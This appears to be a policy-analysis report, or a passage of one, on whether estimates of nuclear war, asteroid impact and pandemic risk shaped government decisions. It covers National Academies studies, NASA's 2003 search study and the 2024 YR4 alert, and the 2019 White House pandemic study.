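The U.S. Congress asked "whether a risk assessment framework is applicable" to nuclear war and nuclear terrorism. Hellman urged the committee studying the question to go further and assess how great the risk is, whether it is acceptable, and how governments can reduce it. The committee's task did not include doing its own risk analysis, and it did not estimate a probability.

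In 2023 a National Academies committee concluded that the policy relevance of an overall risk analysis "is unclear". In the chapter on applying the methods, the committee wrote that the specific number "may have little or no policy relevance".

There is little evidence for estimating the risk of nuclear war. Nuclear wars are rare, analysts can learn little about a modern one from the bombings of Hiroshima and Nagasaki, and they know much less about social, economic and climatic damage than about blast. Unlike an earthquake, an adversary reacts to new weapons and alert rules, so the risk changes as governments act on their estimates of it. Experts also disagree about whether more warheads or better missile defences raise or lower the risk of war. Even leaders who accept the same estimate may tolerate different amounts of risk.

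The National Academies committee was more positive about narrower questions of the kind agencies already ask, such as how likely a detector at a border crossing is to notice a given level of radiation, or which nuclear facilities to inspect and how often. It also concluded that relative risks may be more useful to a decision maker than absolute ones, and easier to explain.

Hellman answered this in his comments to the committee. He argued that people reject proposals such as ending launch on warning because they think the change would be dangerous, but they cannot know whether it is more dangerous than the present policy without knowing how dangerous that policy is. He is right about the arithmetic. Suppose that lowering the alert level halves the risk of a launch on a false alarm but raises the risk of a deliberate attack by 0.05 percentage points per year. If the false-alarm risk is 1 per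 cent per year, the change removes 0.5 points and is well worth making. If the false-alarm risk is 0.01 per cent, it removes only 0.005 points and leaves the country less safe.

A hundredfold error in the false-alarm estimate can therefore reverse the decision, so the absolute level matters in principle. But a better estimate will not settle the argument if experts cannot agree whether lower alert raises or lowers the risk of deliberate attack. This disagreement is a more serious obstacle than the width of Hellman's range, because narrowing the range would not resolve it.

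### How officials judge the risk in practice

For the second phase of its study, the National Academies committee spent seven months in classified meetings, asking US agencies how they assess nuclear risk and how they use the results. It found many analyses of specific questions but few of the overall risk of war. The expanded public version of its report appeared in 2024.

One exception was a tool at US Strategic Command, which operates the country's nuclear forces. Its staff produce a "risk of strategic deterrence failure" assessment for each nuclear-armed adversary and update it daily. The commander summarises the results each week for the defence secretary and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, and officers briefed the president at least twice early in the Russia-Ukraine crisis. The assessment has the audience that Hellman wanted, but it is qualitative and leaves out inadvertent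 and accidental launches, the danger that Barrett and colleagues had tried to measure. The committee found that other agencies either did not know about the tool or dismissed it.

Most officials who shape strategy instead rely on what the National Academies committee calls intelligence-informed leadership judgment. They read reports on an adversary's intentions and capabilities and then decide. This is quick, but oversight rules normally keep intelligence agencies from analysing how an adversary would react to US plans. Officials who consider only the most likely case or the worst case can also miss the cases in between.

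Estimates of consequences have a similar gap. The Defense Threat Reduction Agency maintains the Pentagon's models of nuclear damage, which mainly cover blast and other prompt effects on military objectives. Its modellers told the committee that, apart from electromagnetic pulse, nobody had asked them to fill the gaps the committee had identified in 2023, such as fire, climate and social collapse. The agency needs a formal requirement before it does such work. Until it has one, even major improvements in the science may not change the figures that planners see.

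The Department of Homeland Security uses probabilistic risk assessment for nuclear terrorism, building scenarios from types of group, target and weapon. Even there, the committee could not tell how the results guided strategy across the government.

### The 50 per cent estimate of autumn 2022

David Sanger of the *New York Times* reported in March 2024 that the CIA had warned President Biden that the chance of Russia using a nuclear weapon might rise to 50 per cent or more if Ukrainian forces broke through Russian lines in the south and looked able to retake Crimea. Bob Woodward's book *War* (2024) describes an assessment of the risk of Russian nuclear use that rose from 5 to 10 and then to 50 per cent.

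The 50 per cent estimate was conditional on a Russian collapse, so it does not mean that US analysts thought nuclear use was as likely as not. If a collapse had a 1 in 5 chance, that scenario would add 10 percentage points to the overall probability of nuclear use. Russia withdrew from the city of Kherson in November 2022 without the collapse that officials feared, so the absence of a nuclear strike does not prove the estimate wrong.

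According to Woodward, Biden told his staff to contact the Russians through every channel. Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin warned his Russian counterpart by telephone in October, and CIA director William Burns met the head of Russia's foreign intelligence service in Ankara in November. US officials also encouraged China and India to speak out against using nuclear weapons.

The timing fits instrumental use, but there are other explanations. Vladimir Putin had publicly made nuclear threats, and Russian officials were accusing Ukraine of preparing a radioactive "dirty bomb". The White House had also begun planning much earlier. According to press reports cited by the National Academies committee, a "tiger team" created in February 2022 considered responses to Russian use of weapons of mass destruction, so contingency planning did not depend on a 50 per cent estimate. The urgent personal warnings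 are easier to link to the estimate, since they came after the reported rise and addressed the same danger.

Officials could act on this estimate more easily than on a yearly probability of nuclear war. It concerned one leader, one battlefield and a period of weeks, and it named a condition that officials could watch for. They could also respond specifically, such as by telling Moscow what would follow a nuclear strike. The estimate came from analysts whose job was to inform those officials.

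### Nuclear winter, a consequence without a probability

In December 1983 Richard Turco, Carl Sagan and three colleagues published in *Science* a model of the smoke and dust that a nuclear war would put into the atmosphere. In many of their simulations of wars involving several thousand megatons, sunlight fell to a few per cent of normal and land temperatures dropped to between minus 15 and minus 25 degrees Celsius. They did not estimate the probability of such a war, but their results implied that an attacker could destroy its own country even if nobody fired back, which matters for deterrence however likely war is. Later modellers found milder cooling, but in 2023 a National Academies committee judged that recent climate studies had reinforced the basic finding.

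Ronald Reagan told the *New York Times* in 1985 that reputable scientists believed a nuclear war could have no victor, and Mikhail Gorbachev recalled in 2000 that models of nuclear winter had been a great stimulus to act. These remarks are evidence that the models influenced leaders' thinking, but Gorbachev's came long after the treaties of the late 1980s and early 1990s, and he also had economic reasons to want them. Reagan's thinking had other sources, including the 1983 television film *The Day After*, which depressed him and confirmed his belief in a strong deterrent. In March 1985 the Pentagon told Congress that the nuclear winter theory strengthened the case for existing policy, including missile defence. Historians such as Lawrence Badash and Paul Rubinson find little sign that the theory changed US weapons policy.

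### The position in 2026

New START, the last treaty limiting US and Russian long-range nuclear forces, expired on 5 February 2026 without a successor. It had capped each side at 1,550 deployed strategic warheads. Russia had suspended its participation in 2023, citing US support for Ukraine, and the Trump administration wanted a new agreement that included China. The two governments argued about inspections, the balance of forces and the war in Ukraine, and neither based its public case on an estimate of the probability of nuclear war.

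Official research has moved towards the consequences of nuclear war. In the defence act for fiscal 2021, the US Congress ordered a separate National Academies study of the environmental effects. In its 2025 report, that committee traced the effects from explosions through fires and smoke to climate, crops and society, and found large uncertainties in that sequence. The UN General Assembly voted in December 2024 to create a panel of 21 scientists on the physical and social effects of nuclear war, which is due to report in 2027. These projects do not estimate how likely a war is, so they avoid the main reason that the 2023 committee gave for doubting an overall estimate. Their results will reach US war plans only if the Pentagon requires planners to use them.

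Hellman's estimate was used conceptually in the decision to commission the National Academies study. The public record shows no instrumental use of his estimate, the model by Barrett and colleagues or the 2024 survey in decisions about arsenals, alert levels, treaties or budgets. US officials probably used the 2022 intelligence estimate instrumentally, in deciding the timing and urgency of their warnings to Russia. US and Soviet leaders used the idea of nuclear winter conceptually, and the Pentagon used it symbolically in its case for missile defence.

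## Asteroid impact risk: the search target, the budget and the 2025 alert

The risk of an asteroid impact is easier to estimate than the risk of nuclear war, because asteroids leave craters, follow orbits that astronomers can compute decades ahead, and do not react to forecasts. Even so, two estimates from this field had very different effects. In 2003 a NASA team estimated the average yearly toll from undiscovered asteroids, but NASA did not confirm funding to build a space telescope to find them until 19 years later. In January 2025 astronomers put the chance that one asteroid would hit Earth in 2032 at just over 1 per cent, and the United Nations told its member states about it within three days.

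### How NASA reached 300 casualties a year

In 1998 NASA adopted the goal of finding 90 per cent of near-Earth objects more than a kilometre across by the end of 2008. Near-Earth objects are asteroids and comets whose orbits bring them close to Earth, and one that large could disturb the global climate. By 2002 the search was going well enough that NASA asked a team of astronomers and engineers whether it should look for smaller objects too. The team, chaired by Grant Stokes of MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, answered in NASA's *Study to Determine the Feasibility of Extending the Search for Near-Earth Objects* (2003).

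The team began by estimating how many asteroids exist, including those that nobody had seen. Astronomers can work back from the craters on the Moon, or take a telescope's discoveries and correct for the objects it would have missed. They can also check how often a survey comes across asteroids that are already in the catalogue. If half of its detections are old ones, the catalogue is about half complete. The team fitted a single curve to such results and kept only the objects whose orbits pass within 7.5 million kilometres of Earth's, about a fifth of the total. For these "potentially hazardous" objects the curve is

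N = 198 × D^(−2.354)

where N is the number of objects larger than D kilometres. It gives about 200 objects larger than a kilometre and about 20,000 larger than 140 metres.

Each of these objects has roughly an 8 in a billion chance of hitting Earth each year. Multiplying by the number of objects gives about one impact every half a million years from those larger than a kilometre, and about one every 6,000 years from those larger than 140 metres.

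The team then estimated the damage for each size of object, using earlier calculations of blast damage for impacts on land. An object 62 metres across would devastate everything within about 17 kilometres, an area that would hold 11,000 people if the world's population were spread evenly over the Earth's surface. Objects of about that size arrive once every 1,600 years, so they add about 7 deaths per year to the average. When the team replaced the simplified even spread with a real population map, about three-quarters of impacts killed nobody, because they happened over oceans or empty land.

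For impacts at sea, the team counted the people living within the tsunami's reach. Most of the danger came from waves only a few metres high, and the team expected most people to escape them. It suggested that perhaps 10 per cent of those affected would die and treated the count as a stand-in for property damage, but still called those affected "casualties".

For the largest objects, the team assumed that an impact by one about 1.6 kilometres across would kill a tenth of humanity, with a further tenth for each doubling of the object's mass. This gave an average of about 1,000 deaths per year before any search, which the team expected existing surveys to cut to 88 by 2008. Surveys lower the average without moving any asteroids, because an asteroid no longer adds to it once astronomers have tracked it and ruled out a collision.

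The remaining risk in 2008 was about 293 casualties a year, which the team rounded to 300. Land impacts accounted for 17 per cent of this, tsunamis for 53 per cent and global effects for 30 per cent. The low and high estimates were 81 and 1,105. These are expected annual losses, which average rare disasters over many years with no casualties. The team calculated that a fatal land impact happens about once in 1,500 years.

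### What the search would buy

The team recommended a search that would remove 90 per cent of the risk from objects smaller than a kilometre. It calculated that this required cataloguing 90 per cent of the potentially hazardous objects larger than 140 metres. Objects below about 110 metres are far more numerous but accounted for only about 7 per cent of that risk.

The 140-metre target did not depend much on the total risk, because asteroids of a given size accounted for almost the same share of that risk in the low, middle and high estimates.

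To estimate what the search would cost, NASA's team simulated telescopes of different sizes on the ground and in space, allowing for clouds, moonlight and other obstacles. Several systems could reach the target in 7 to 20 years, for $236 million to $397 million.

The study's figures can give a rough cost per casualty avoided, assuming that a finished catalogue removes 90 per cent of the remaining risk and stays useful for 20 years, and that a casualty avoided later counts as much as one avoided today.

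| What counts as a casualty | Avoided per year | Cost of the search per casualty avoided |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone the team counted | About 260 | $45,000 to $75,000 |
| Only 10 per cent of those in tsunami zones | About 140 | $85,000 to $140,000 |
| As above, without global effects | About 60 | $200,000 to $330,000 |

The last row is probably the fairest to use for a new search, because the team thought that even modest improvements to the existing surveys would remove the global risk. The team valued a life at $1.6 million as a world average and at about $7 million for an American, so the search looks like a bargain in every row. If the risk were ten times lower, the cost in the last row would rise to between $2 million and $3.3 million, and the search would be worth funding at the American value but not at the world average.

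The table overstates the case for the search in two ways. First, the full benefit would come only after the years needed to build the catalogue, and the team's own analysis discounted it for that delay. Second, the catalogue would save lives only if someone deflected the asteroid or evacuated the area. The team assumed that decades of warning would make deflection possible and did not include its cost.

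### How 140 metres got into the law

At a House hearing in October 2002, before the study, witnesses discussed larger objects. David Morrison of NASA's Ames Research Center said that those of 200 to 300 metres posed the greatest tsunami danger, and another witness described a proposed telescope that could find most objects down to 300 metres. Edward Weiler, NASA's head of space science, thought that extending the search was premature and that NASA should not take part if the search used ground-based telescopes. The subcommittee's chairman, Dana Rohrabacher, pointed to three close approaches by asteroids that year (Cowing, 2002, *Asteroid Threat Discussed by U.S. Congress*).

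The study came out in August 2003. Stokes testified at a Senate hearing on near-Earth objects the following April (Morrison, 2004, *Astronauts Schweickart and Lu testify before Congress*). In June 2004 Rohrabacher introduced a bill to extend the search, but it made no progress. He introduced another in March 2005, and the House Committee on Science approved it by voice vote that May.

The House Committee on Science's report on the bill, *George E. Brown, Jr. Near-Earth Object Survey Act* (2005), does not mention the 2003 study. Its summary of hearings covers only the one from October 2002. In support of the bill, it cites "recent press accounts of asteroids passing close to the Earth", and it sets the target at 100 metres.

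Rohrabacher's statement to the committee was about Apophis, an asteroid about 320 metres across that will pass Earth in 2029 at less than a tenth of the Moon's distance. Astronomers discovered it in 2004 and, that December, for a time gave it a 2.7 per cent chance of hitting Earth. This alarm came too late to explain Rohrabacher's first bill, but it may help explain why the second advanced.

The U.S. Congress included the survey in section 321 of the NASA authorization act it passed that December. The US Code (2016) requires NASA to search for objects of at least 140 metres and sets a goal of cataloguing 90 per cent of them within 15 years. The 2003 study is by far the most likely source of the 140-metre figure, because the number is unusual, the study had recommended it together with the 90 per cent goal, and a Senate subcommittee had heard from the study's chairman. Raising the minimum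 size from 100 to 140 metres cut the number of objects to find by more than half on the study's curve.

The law did not adopt the rest of the team's reasoning. NASA's team had asked for goals stated as a share of the risk removed, but the law's goal is based on the number of objects. The team had also applied its 90 per cent only to potentially hazardous objects. The survey under the law covers everything whose orbit comes within 1.3 times Earth's distance from the Sun, according to NASA's 2007 report to Congress, published by SpaceNews. This larger group has about five times as many objects, and many of them could not threaten Earth until their orbits had shifted over thousands of years.

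### Spending and the risk estimate

The House bill would have authorized $20 million a year for 2006 and 2007. The final law set a deadline but provided no funding, according to *How NASA's Planetary Defense Budget Grew By More Than 4000%* (Dreier, 2019). Dreier is head of space policy at the Planetary Society, which campaigns for space exploration.

The law also required NASA to recommend a way of doing the survey and propose a budget, but NASA did neither in its 2007 report. A committee member was "disappointed and concerned" at the omission, according to an opening statement published by the House Committee on Science, Space, and Technology. Spaceflight Now reported that a National Research Council report in early 2010 found that neither Congress nor the administration had requested or provided the money to complete the survey.

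For years NASA spent about $4 million annually on near-Earth objects, roughly 0.02 per cent of its budget and less than its headquarters staff spent on travel.

| Fiscal year | Spending, millions of dollars | Main change |
|---|---|---|
| 2009 | 3.7 | None, four years after the law |
| 2011 | 7.8 | White House had asked for 20.8 |
| 2012 | 20.4 | Asteroids now a destination for astronauts |
| 2014 | 40.5 | Plan to bring a small asteroid to the Moon |
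| 2017 | 60 | Congress adds money for a deflection test |
| 2019 | 157 | Deflection test takes 98 of the total |
| 2023 | 137.8 | Separate budget line for planetary defence |

Dreier links the first two large funding increases to human spaceflight. In 2010 the Obama administration cancelled NASA's programme to return astronauts to the Moon and made a near-Earth asteroid one of the new destinations. In the same budget request, it proposed a fivefold increase in funding for the search for near-Earth objects, which it justified partly by the need to find asteroids that might be "destinations and resources" for exploration. The second increase, a doubling, came with a plan to have a robotic spacecraft tow a small asteroid into orbit around the Moon for astronauts to study, which required NASA to find a suitable asteroid first.

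The increases that followed had other causes. Congress began paying for DART, a spacecraft that would hit an asteroid to change its orbit, before NASA had formally proposed the mission. Dreier attributes this to the Maryland laboratory that managed DART, which was finishing another spacecraft and had no planetary mission to follow it. DART changed an asteroid's orbit in September 2022.

Dreier infers the link to human spaceflight from timing and from the wording of the budget requests. The 2011 request also cited the National Research Council's report, so expert advice on the hazard contributed something to the first increase. But no new estimate of the risk can explain a fortyfold rise in spending. As Dreier points out, the arguments for the search were the same in 2019 as in 2005.

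Dramatic events are another possible explanation for the new policies. Fragments of a comet hit Jupiter in 1994, and that year a House bill called for a search for objects at least a kilometre across. The films *Deep Impact* and *Armageddon* came out in 1998, the year NASA began its search. The discovery of the asteroid Apophis preceded the 2005 law. The timing of these events matches new policies much better than new funding. A decade after the 1998 search began, spending was still about $4 million a year.

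An asteroid exploded over the Russian city of Chelyabinsk in February 2013, injuring more than 1,000 people. By then the White House had already settled on the request that doubled the budget to $40 million.

### The missed deadline and the new telescope

NASA had found about 40 per cent of near-Earth objects larger than 140 metres by January 2019 and about 45 per cent by April 2025. Its deadline for finding 90 per cent was the end of 2020.

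NASA is now relying on NEO Surveyor, a space telescope that detects asteroids by their heat. Dark asteroids reflect little sunlight and can be brighter in infrared than in visible light. For years the telescope's backers entered it in competitions for planetary science missions, but it never won because finding dangerous asteroids is not mainly a scientific aim. It advanced only after planetary defence had its own budget line. The NASA authorization act of 2022 required the agency to give priority to the telescope and to report every year until it reaches the 90 per cent goal.

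Funding constraints then delayed the launch from 2026 to 2028 and raised the estimated cost from $1 billion to $1.6 billion, according to the NASA Office of Inspector General's *NASA's Implementation and Management of Its Planetary Defense Strategy* (2025). The telescope should need 10 to 12 years of operation to meet the goal, so it would finish around 2040. It costs at least four times what the 2003 team expected to spend on a whole search, before adjusting for inflation. At that price, the strictest calculation above gives about $1.3 million per casualty avoided. That figure still counts the objects that other telescopes have already found. The search still looks worth funding, though less clearly than before.

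The NASA Office of Inspector General, the agency's internal auditor, also found that a single full-time civil servant oversaw NASA's planetary defence office in May 2025. The auditor's first recommendation was to give NEO Surveyor stable funding. NASA had been considering sending an existing spacecraft to study Apophis, but the budget request for fiscal 2026 proposed ending that mission.

### The alert over 2024 YR4

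On 27 December 2024 a telescope in Chile detected the asteroid 2024 YR4, which had passed Earth two days earlier. Astronomers first calculated that it had about a 0.05 per cent chance of hitting Earth on 22 December 2032.

Space agencies and astronomers had already agreed what to do if such a number grew. They belong to the International Asteroid Warning Network (IAWN), which shares observations and issues warnings, and to a separate group that advises on missions to deflect an asteroid. The main thresholds were:

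| Who acts | Threshold | Action | In 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| NASA | 1 per cent chance of impact | Notify its leaders and other US agencies | Notices from 28 January |
| IAWN | Over 1 per cent, object larger than 10 metres | Warn the UN and the mission-planning group | Notice on 29 January |
| Mission-planning group | Over 1 per cent, larger than 50 metres, within 50 years | Start planning missions (recommended) | Postponed on 5 February |

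An impact probability often rises before it falls, even when the asteroid is going to miss. Suppose astronomers know only that an asteroid will cross Earth's path somewhere along a line a million kilometres long. Earth is about 13,000 kilometres wide, so if it lies on that line, the chance of a hit is about 1.3 per cent. If better observations shorten the line to 400,000 kilometres and Earth is still on it, the chance rises to about 3.2 per cent. Once the line has shrunk enough to leave Earth outside it, the chance drops to almost nothing.

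By mid-January Davide Farnocchia, who calculates orbits at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, expected the estimated impact probability to reach 1 per cent by late February or early March. A colleague thought it might reach 4 or 5 per cent before hopefully falling to zero.

*Lessons Learned from Near-Earth Asteroid 2024 YR4* (Borzych, 2025) is the detailed record of the response, written inside the NASA office that ran it. Its praise for the response therefore deserves some caution, but Borzych went through 900 emails and interviewed 36 specialists, and the times in the review are precise.

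On 27 January three centres, in California and Europe, agreed that the chance of impact had passed 1 per cent. At 8:56 the next evening, Kelly Fast, NASA's acting planetary defence officer, notified the agency's leaders in an email that included the words "This is not an exercise." A minute later she wrote to other parts of the US government, including the emergency management agency. On the evening of 29 January she sent the warning network's notice to the UN and the mission-planning group, giving the chance as 1.3 per cent and the asteroid's width as 40 to 90 metres. The network had never issued such a notice outside an exercise. The UN's space office told member states on 30 January.

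NASA's estimate of the chance of impact peaked at 3.1 per cent on 18 February, while the two European centres put it at 2.8 and 2.3 per cent. New observations lowered the chance to below 1 per cent two days later. On 24 February, with the chance at 0.004 per cent, Fast sent a second round of notices to say that the asteroid was no longer a significant threat.

More than 60 observatories and instruments contributed over 500 observations. The rising probability of an impact clearly drove much of this work, but the work began before the probability reached the 1 per cent threshold. Astronomers had made 226 observations by the middle of January, and planning to use the James Webb Space Telescope began around 14 January, when the chance was still below 1 per cent. As the asteroid moved away and faded, only larger telescopes could follow it, and the growing chance of an impact gave astronomers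 the strong reason they needed to claim time on them. The Webb telescope later measured the asteroid at about 60 metres across.

The asteroid reached the threshold too late for radar observations, which can fix an orbit very precisely. It left the range of NASA's Goldstone radar around 29 December, before the agency had confirmed even a low-level alert. The Arecibo radar in Puerto Rico could have reached it after that, but collapsed in 2020. Lance Benner, a radar specialist at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory, thinks Arecibo would probably have ruled out the impact early on. NASA has since tested alerting observatories earlier, using an asteroid that briefly reached a lower warning level in April 2025.

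As the danger to Earth disappeared, the chance that the asteroid would hit the Moon rose, reaching 4.3 per cent in June 2025. Neither the network nor NASA's planetary defence office had instructions to monitor lunar impacts. After the Webb telescope observed the asteroid again in February 2026, the chance of a lunar impact fell to zero on 5 March, according to IAWN's *2024 YR4*.

### Why one estimate took days and the other took years

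The size of the expected loss does not explain the difference. In the 2003 study, an impact by an object about as large as 2024 YR4 kills 11,000 people on average. Multiplying that by the asteroid's peak impact probability of 3.1 per cent gives about 340 expected deaths, close to the study's estimate of 300 casualties a year from all undiscovered asteroids. The comparison is crude because the average ignores where 2024 YR4 might have landed. But the 300 casualties were expected every year and the 340 deaths only on a single day in 2032, so on expected losses alone the older estimate deserved the stronger response.

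The 2025 alert required much less of its recipients than the 2003 team's request did. Fast needed to send some emails, and astronomers needed telescope time, which observatories already had ways of granting at short notice. The 2003 team was asking for a few hundred million dollars from NASA, whose head of space science had doubted that the search was the agency's job.

NASA and its partners had also settled in advance which probability would lead to a notice, who would send it and who would receive it, so nobody had to argue in January 2025 about whether a 1.3 per cent chance of impact was worth reporting. Congress and NASA had no equivalent rule for expected losses, such as a number of casualties per year above which the government must fund a search. The 2005 law set a search target and a deadline, but missing the deadline triggered nothing, and the 2022 act added only an annual report.

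Agreeing on a threshold does not guarantee fast or expensive action. The World Bank's pandemic insurance had a preset trigger and still paid out late. The conditions for planning a deflection mission were met in January 2025, but they were only guidance, and the group decided to wait until the asteroid faded from view in April or May. That was sensible given how such probabilities usually behave, and it turned out well, but the delay could have been harmful if the asteroid had stayed on course. NASA analysts later found that the best reconnaissance mission would have had to launch in December 2025, sooner than anyone could currently build one.

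If the estimated impact probability had been ten times lower, at 0.13 per cent instead of 1.3, the network would have had no reason to warn the UN. Asteroids reach the lowest warning level two or three times a year without any such notice. A tenfold error in the 2003 study's estimate of the total risk would not have moved the 140-metre target, and there is no sign that it would have changed NASA's spending, which stayed flat for years after the study and then rose for other reasons.

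Congress probably made instrumental use of NASA's 2003 study when it chose 140 metres and 90 per cent for the 2005 law, which in turn gave NEO Surveyor its goal. The study had no visible instrumental use in the budgets that followed, where risk estimates had at most a conceptual use. The impact probability for 2024 YR4 had instrumental use in the decision to notify governments and the UN, and in astronomers' decisions about telescope time. It had none in planning a deflection mission, because the group responsible chose to wait.

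## Pandemic loss estimates before and during COVID-19

Influenza pandemics have repeatedly killed large numbers of people, while no asteroid has done so in recorded history. The 1918 pandemic killed 20 to 50 million people, several times more than all other well-documented influenza pandemics since 1700 combined. Any estimate of the average loss therefore depends on how often analysts expect a pandemic as deadly as 1918's. In the years before COVID-19, economists published two such estimates, and the British government ranked pandemic influenza as its most serious civil emergency risk.

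### The $570 billion estimate

Economists had studied the cost of climate change hundreds of times but the cost of pandemics only a few times. In *The Inclusive Cost of Pandemic Influenza Risk*, Fan, Jamison and Summers (2016) sought a comparable figure for influenza. Earlier studies had mostly counted lost income, and Fan and colleagues added a value for the deaths.

They measured a pandemic's severity by the number of people it kills in every 10,000. In the world of 2015, one death per 10,000 meant 735,000 deaths. They called a pandemic severe if it killed at least 10 in every 10,000. For milder pandemics they relied on history and assumed two per century. For severe ones they fitted a curve to figures from AIR Worldwide, a company that models catastrophes for insurers. The curve gives the yearly chance r of a pandemic that kills at least s in every 10,000 Americans:

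r = (1 + 5.4s)^(−4/3)

They treated 4 deaths per 10,000 Americans as equivalent to 10 per 10,000 worldwide, because they expected death rates to be 4 to 10 times higher in poorer countries than in rich ones. At s = 4 the formula gives 1.6 per cent per year, or once in 63 years.

| | Moderately severe | Severe |
|---|---|---|
| Chance per year | 2 per cent | 1.6 per cent |
| Average deaths if one happens | 1.8 million | 43 million |
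| Expected deaths per year | 37,000 | 680,000 |

The shape of the curve matters most for the worst events. Fan and colleagues compared their curve with an exponential one, which falls much faster, fitted to the same expected toll from severe pandemics. The two curves give similar frequencies for a repeat of 1918, once in 175 years and once in 150. For a pandemic that kills perhaps 100 million people, their curve gives once in 875 years and the exponential gives once in 27 million. AIR's estimate was once in 1,000 years, which was a good reason to reject the exponential.

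Their curve fits the historical record less well. A severe pandemic every 63 years would mean about five since 1700, but their table of past pandemics has only one. The expected toll is still roughly consistent with the record because that one pandemic was so deadly. Spreading 1918's death rate over the 315 years to 2015 and applying it to the 2015 population gives 260,000 to 630,000 deaths a year, not far below the curve's 680,000.

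To put a dollar value on deaths, they used research on how much income people give up to avoid small risks of dying. For a 35-year-old in a high-income country, they valued a 1 in 10,000 risk of death at 1.6 per cent of average yearly income, or about $6.6 million per death. In low-income countries they used 0.7 per cent of a much smaller income, or about $55,000 per death. The expected deaths are valued at $490 billion a year in total. The 28,000 a year in high-income countries account for $180 billion of this, and the 120,000 in low-income countries for only $7 billion.

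Fan and colleagues then added $80 billion for lost income, assuming that a moderately severe pandemic costs 1 per cent of world income and a severe one 4 per cent. (Their stated inputs give about $68 billion, but the difference is too small to matter.) This brought the total to $570 billion a year, or 0.7 per cent of world income. They set a range of 0.4 to 1.0 per cent by widening AIR's margin of error for a single 1918-type pandemic. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change had put the losses from 2.5 degrees of warming at 0.2 to 2 per cent of income.

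About 86 per cent of this expected annual loss is the value of lives lost, which does not appear in a government's accounts. Fan and colleagues left others to estimate what preparedness would cost and how much of the loss it would prevent. They thought the benefits of further investment would probably far exceed the costs, but a finance ministry could not tell from their paper which programme to fund. The signs of progress they cited, such as the Japanese prime minister's interest in health crises, came before the paper, so they cannot be its effects.

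### A White House estimate with a remedy attached

The Council of Economic Advisers, a small office that advises the US president, did put a price on a remedy. It published *Mitigating the Impact of Pandemic Influenza through Vaccine Innovation* in September 2019, about three months before the first known COVID-19 cases. Four influenza pandemics had occurred in the previous 100 years, so the council assumed a 4 per cent chance of a pandemic each year. It worked out four scenarios, in which 20 or 30 per cent of Americans fall ill and the illness is either mild or severe.

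| Share who fall ill | Severity | US deaths | Total cost | Immediate cash cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 per cent | Low | 53,674 | $413 billion | $55 billion |
| 30 per cent | Low | 85,868 | $650 billion | $85 billion |
| 20 per cent | High | 336,321 | $2.4 trillion | $159 billion |
| 30 per cent | High | 538,094 | $3.79 trillion | $250 billion |

The $3.79 trillion again consists mostly of the value of lives, which the council set at between $5.3 million and $12.3 million depending on age. The cash cost covers medical bills and sick people's missed working days. The council left out healthy people who stay at home for fear of infection, because it had no reliable estimate of how many would do so. This was a large omission, because according to World Bank research that Fan and colleagues cite, efforts to avoid infection would account for about 60 per cent of the economic output lost in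 a pandemic as bad as 1918.

The council gave its four scenarios equal weight to calculate an average pandemic loss of $1.8 trillion. With a 4 per cent annual chance of a pandemic, this implies a 1 per cent chance per year of the worst scenario. On the curve that Fan and colleagues used, a US pandemic that deadly has about a 0.25 per cent chance per year.

The council's main interest was in vaccines. Manufacturers grow most influenza vaccine in chicken eggs, which takes six months or more, and a pandemic may peak before then. The council estimated that having a vaccine at the outset would save $730 billion in an average pandemic, and that each week of delay in the first 12 weeks would cost $41 billion. Multiplying $730 billion by the 4 per cent annual chance of a pandemic gives $29 billion a year, or about $90 per American. A dose made with newer, faster methods cost $23 to $53, against $18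 to $20 for an egg-based one, so the council concluded that the faster methods were worth paying for.

A tenfold smaller estimate, $9 per American, would have weakened this conclusion but not reversed it. The cheapest new vaccines would still have been worth their extra price, but the most expensive would not.

### Did the White House ignore it?

In the spring of 2020, the *New York Times* reported that the study had gone "unheeded" inside the administration. This claim is wrong about vaccine policy but largely right about the response to COVID-19.

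President Trump signed *Executive Order 13887* (White House 2019) on 19 September, and the administration released the council's study with it (BioCentury 2019). The order created a task force to write a five-year plan for faster influenza vaccines. It included the council's main economic argument, that the vaccine market does not sufficiently reward speed, but cited none of the council's loss estimates, only the death toll of 1918 and the count of four pandemics in a century. According to the *Times*, the National Security Council had requested the study, so officials were probably already interested in the subject, and the study may have supported a policy they were going to adopt anyway.

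The order supplied no money. Trump made its instructions "subject to the availability of appropriations", and it included no new funding for vaccine development (Schumaker, 2019, *President Trump issues executive order to improve flu vaccine*). In December the health department signed a six-year, $226 million contract with Sanofi Pasteur to expand US production of a vaccine made without eggs (American Hospital Association, 2019). Robert Kadlec, the department's head of preparedness, told Congress that the contract directly supported the order. However, his office had been paying for egg-free vaccines since 2006, and a contract of that size is unlikely to have been developed entirely in the 12 weeks after the order.

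The same testimony (Kadlec 2019, in *Flu Season*) shows officials and legislators using the estimate. Representative Susan Brooks cited the $3.7 trillion estimate and pointed out that the agency responsible for pandemic vaccines had received $270 million for influenza, while the government's multi-year plan called for $775 million. She asked whether the country should spend substantially more. Kadlec quoted the council's figures at length, said that better preparation saves lives, and referred her to the next budget.

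The administration sent that budget to Congress on 10 February 2020, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Department of Health and Human Services*. It proposed cutting the health department as a whole by 10 per cent but, citing the executive order, asked for $95 million more for influenza vaccines and related work, according to the White House's *Department of Health and Human Services*. ASPR's *Fiscal Year 2021 Budget-In-Brief* lists $306 million for pandemic influenza at Kadlec's agency, still less than half of the $775 million.

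The council had valued faster vaccines at $29 billion a year, about 300 times the $95 million increase. An estimate one-tenth as large would still have justified 30 times the increase, so the size of the estimate cannot have determined the size of the request.

Eight days after the budget came out, the council's acting chairman, Tomas Philipson, told reporters that people were overstating the threat of the new coronavirus, Business Insider reported. He said that public health threats did not typically hurt the economy and suggested that the virus would be much milder than a normal influenza season. Philipson had co-written the council's study, and CNN's *Ex-Trump economist says White House was warned of potential pandemic disaster* (2020) reports that he later confirmed that the White House also knew about it.

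James Joyner, a critic of Trump, defended the administration on this point in Outside the Beltway's *White House Warned of Pandemic in September* (2020). He read the study as an argument for vaccine investment and doubted that anyone would have remembered it when a coronavirus appeared in China. The columnist Greg Sargent replied that the study had explained why a pandemic is more dangerous than seasonal influenza, a distinction that officials were blurring. Sargent is right, but the study's numbers make the distinction less clear than its prose does. The expected annual loss from pandemics is about $72 billion on the council's figures, a fifth of the $361 billion it attributed to seasonal influenza. Its worst case also had an immediate cash cost of only about 1 per cent of a year's US output. An economist who remembered the cash cost could have told reporters in good faith that pandemics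 do little economic damage.

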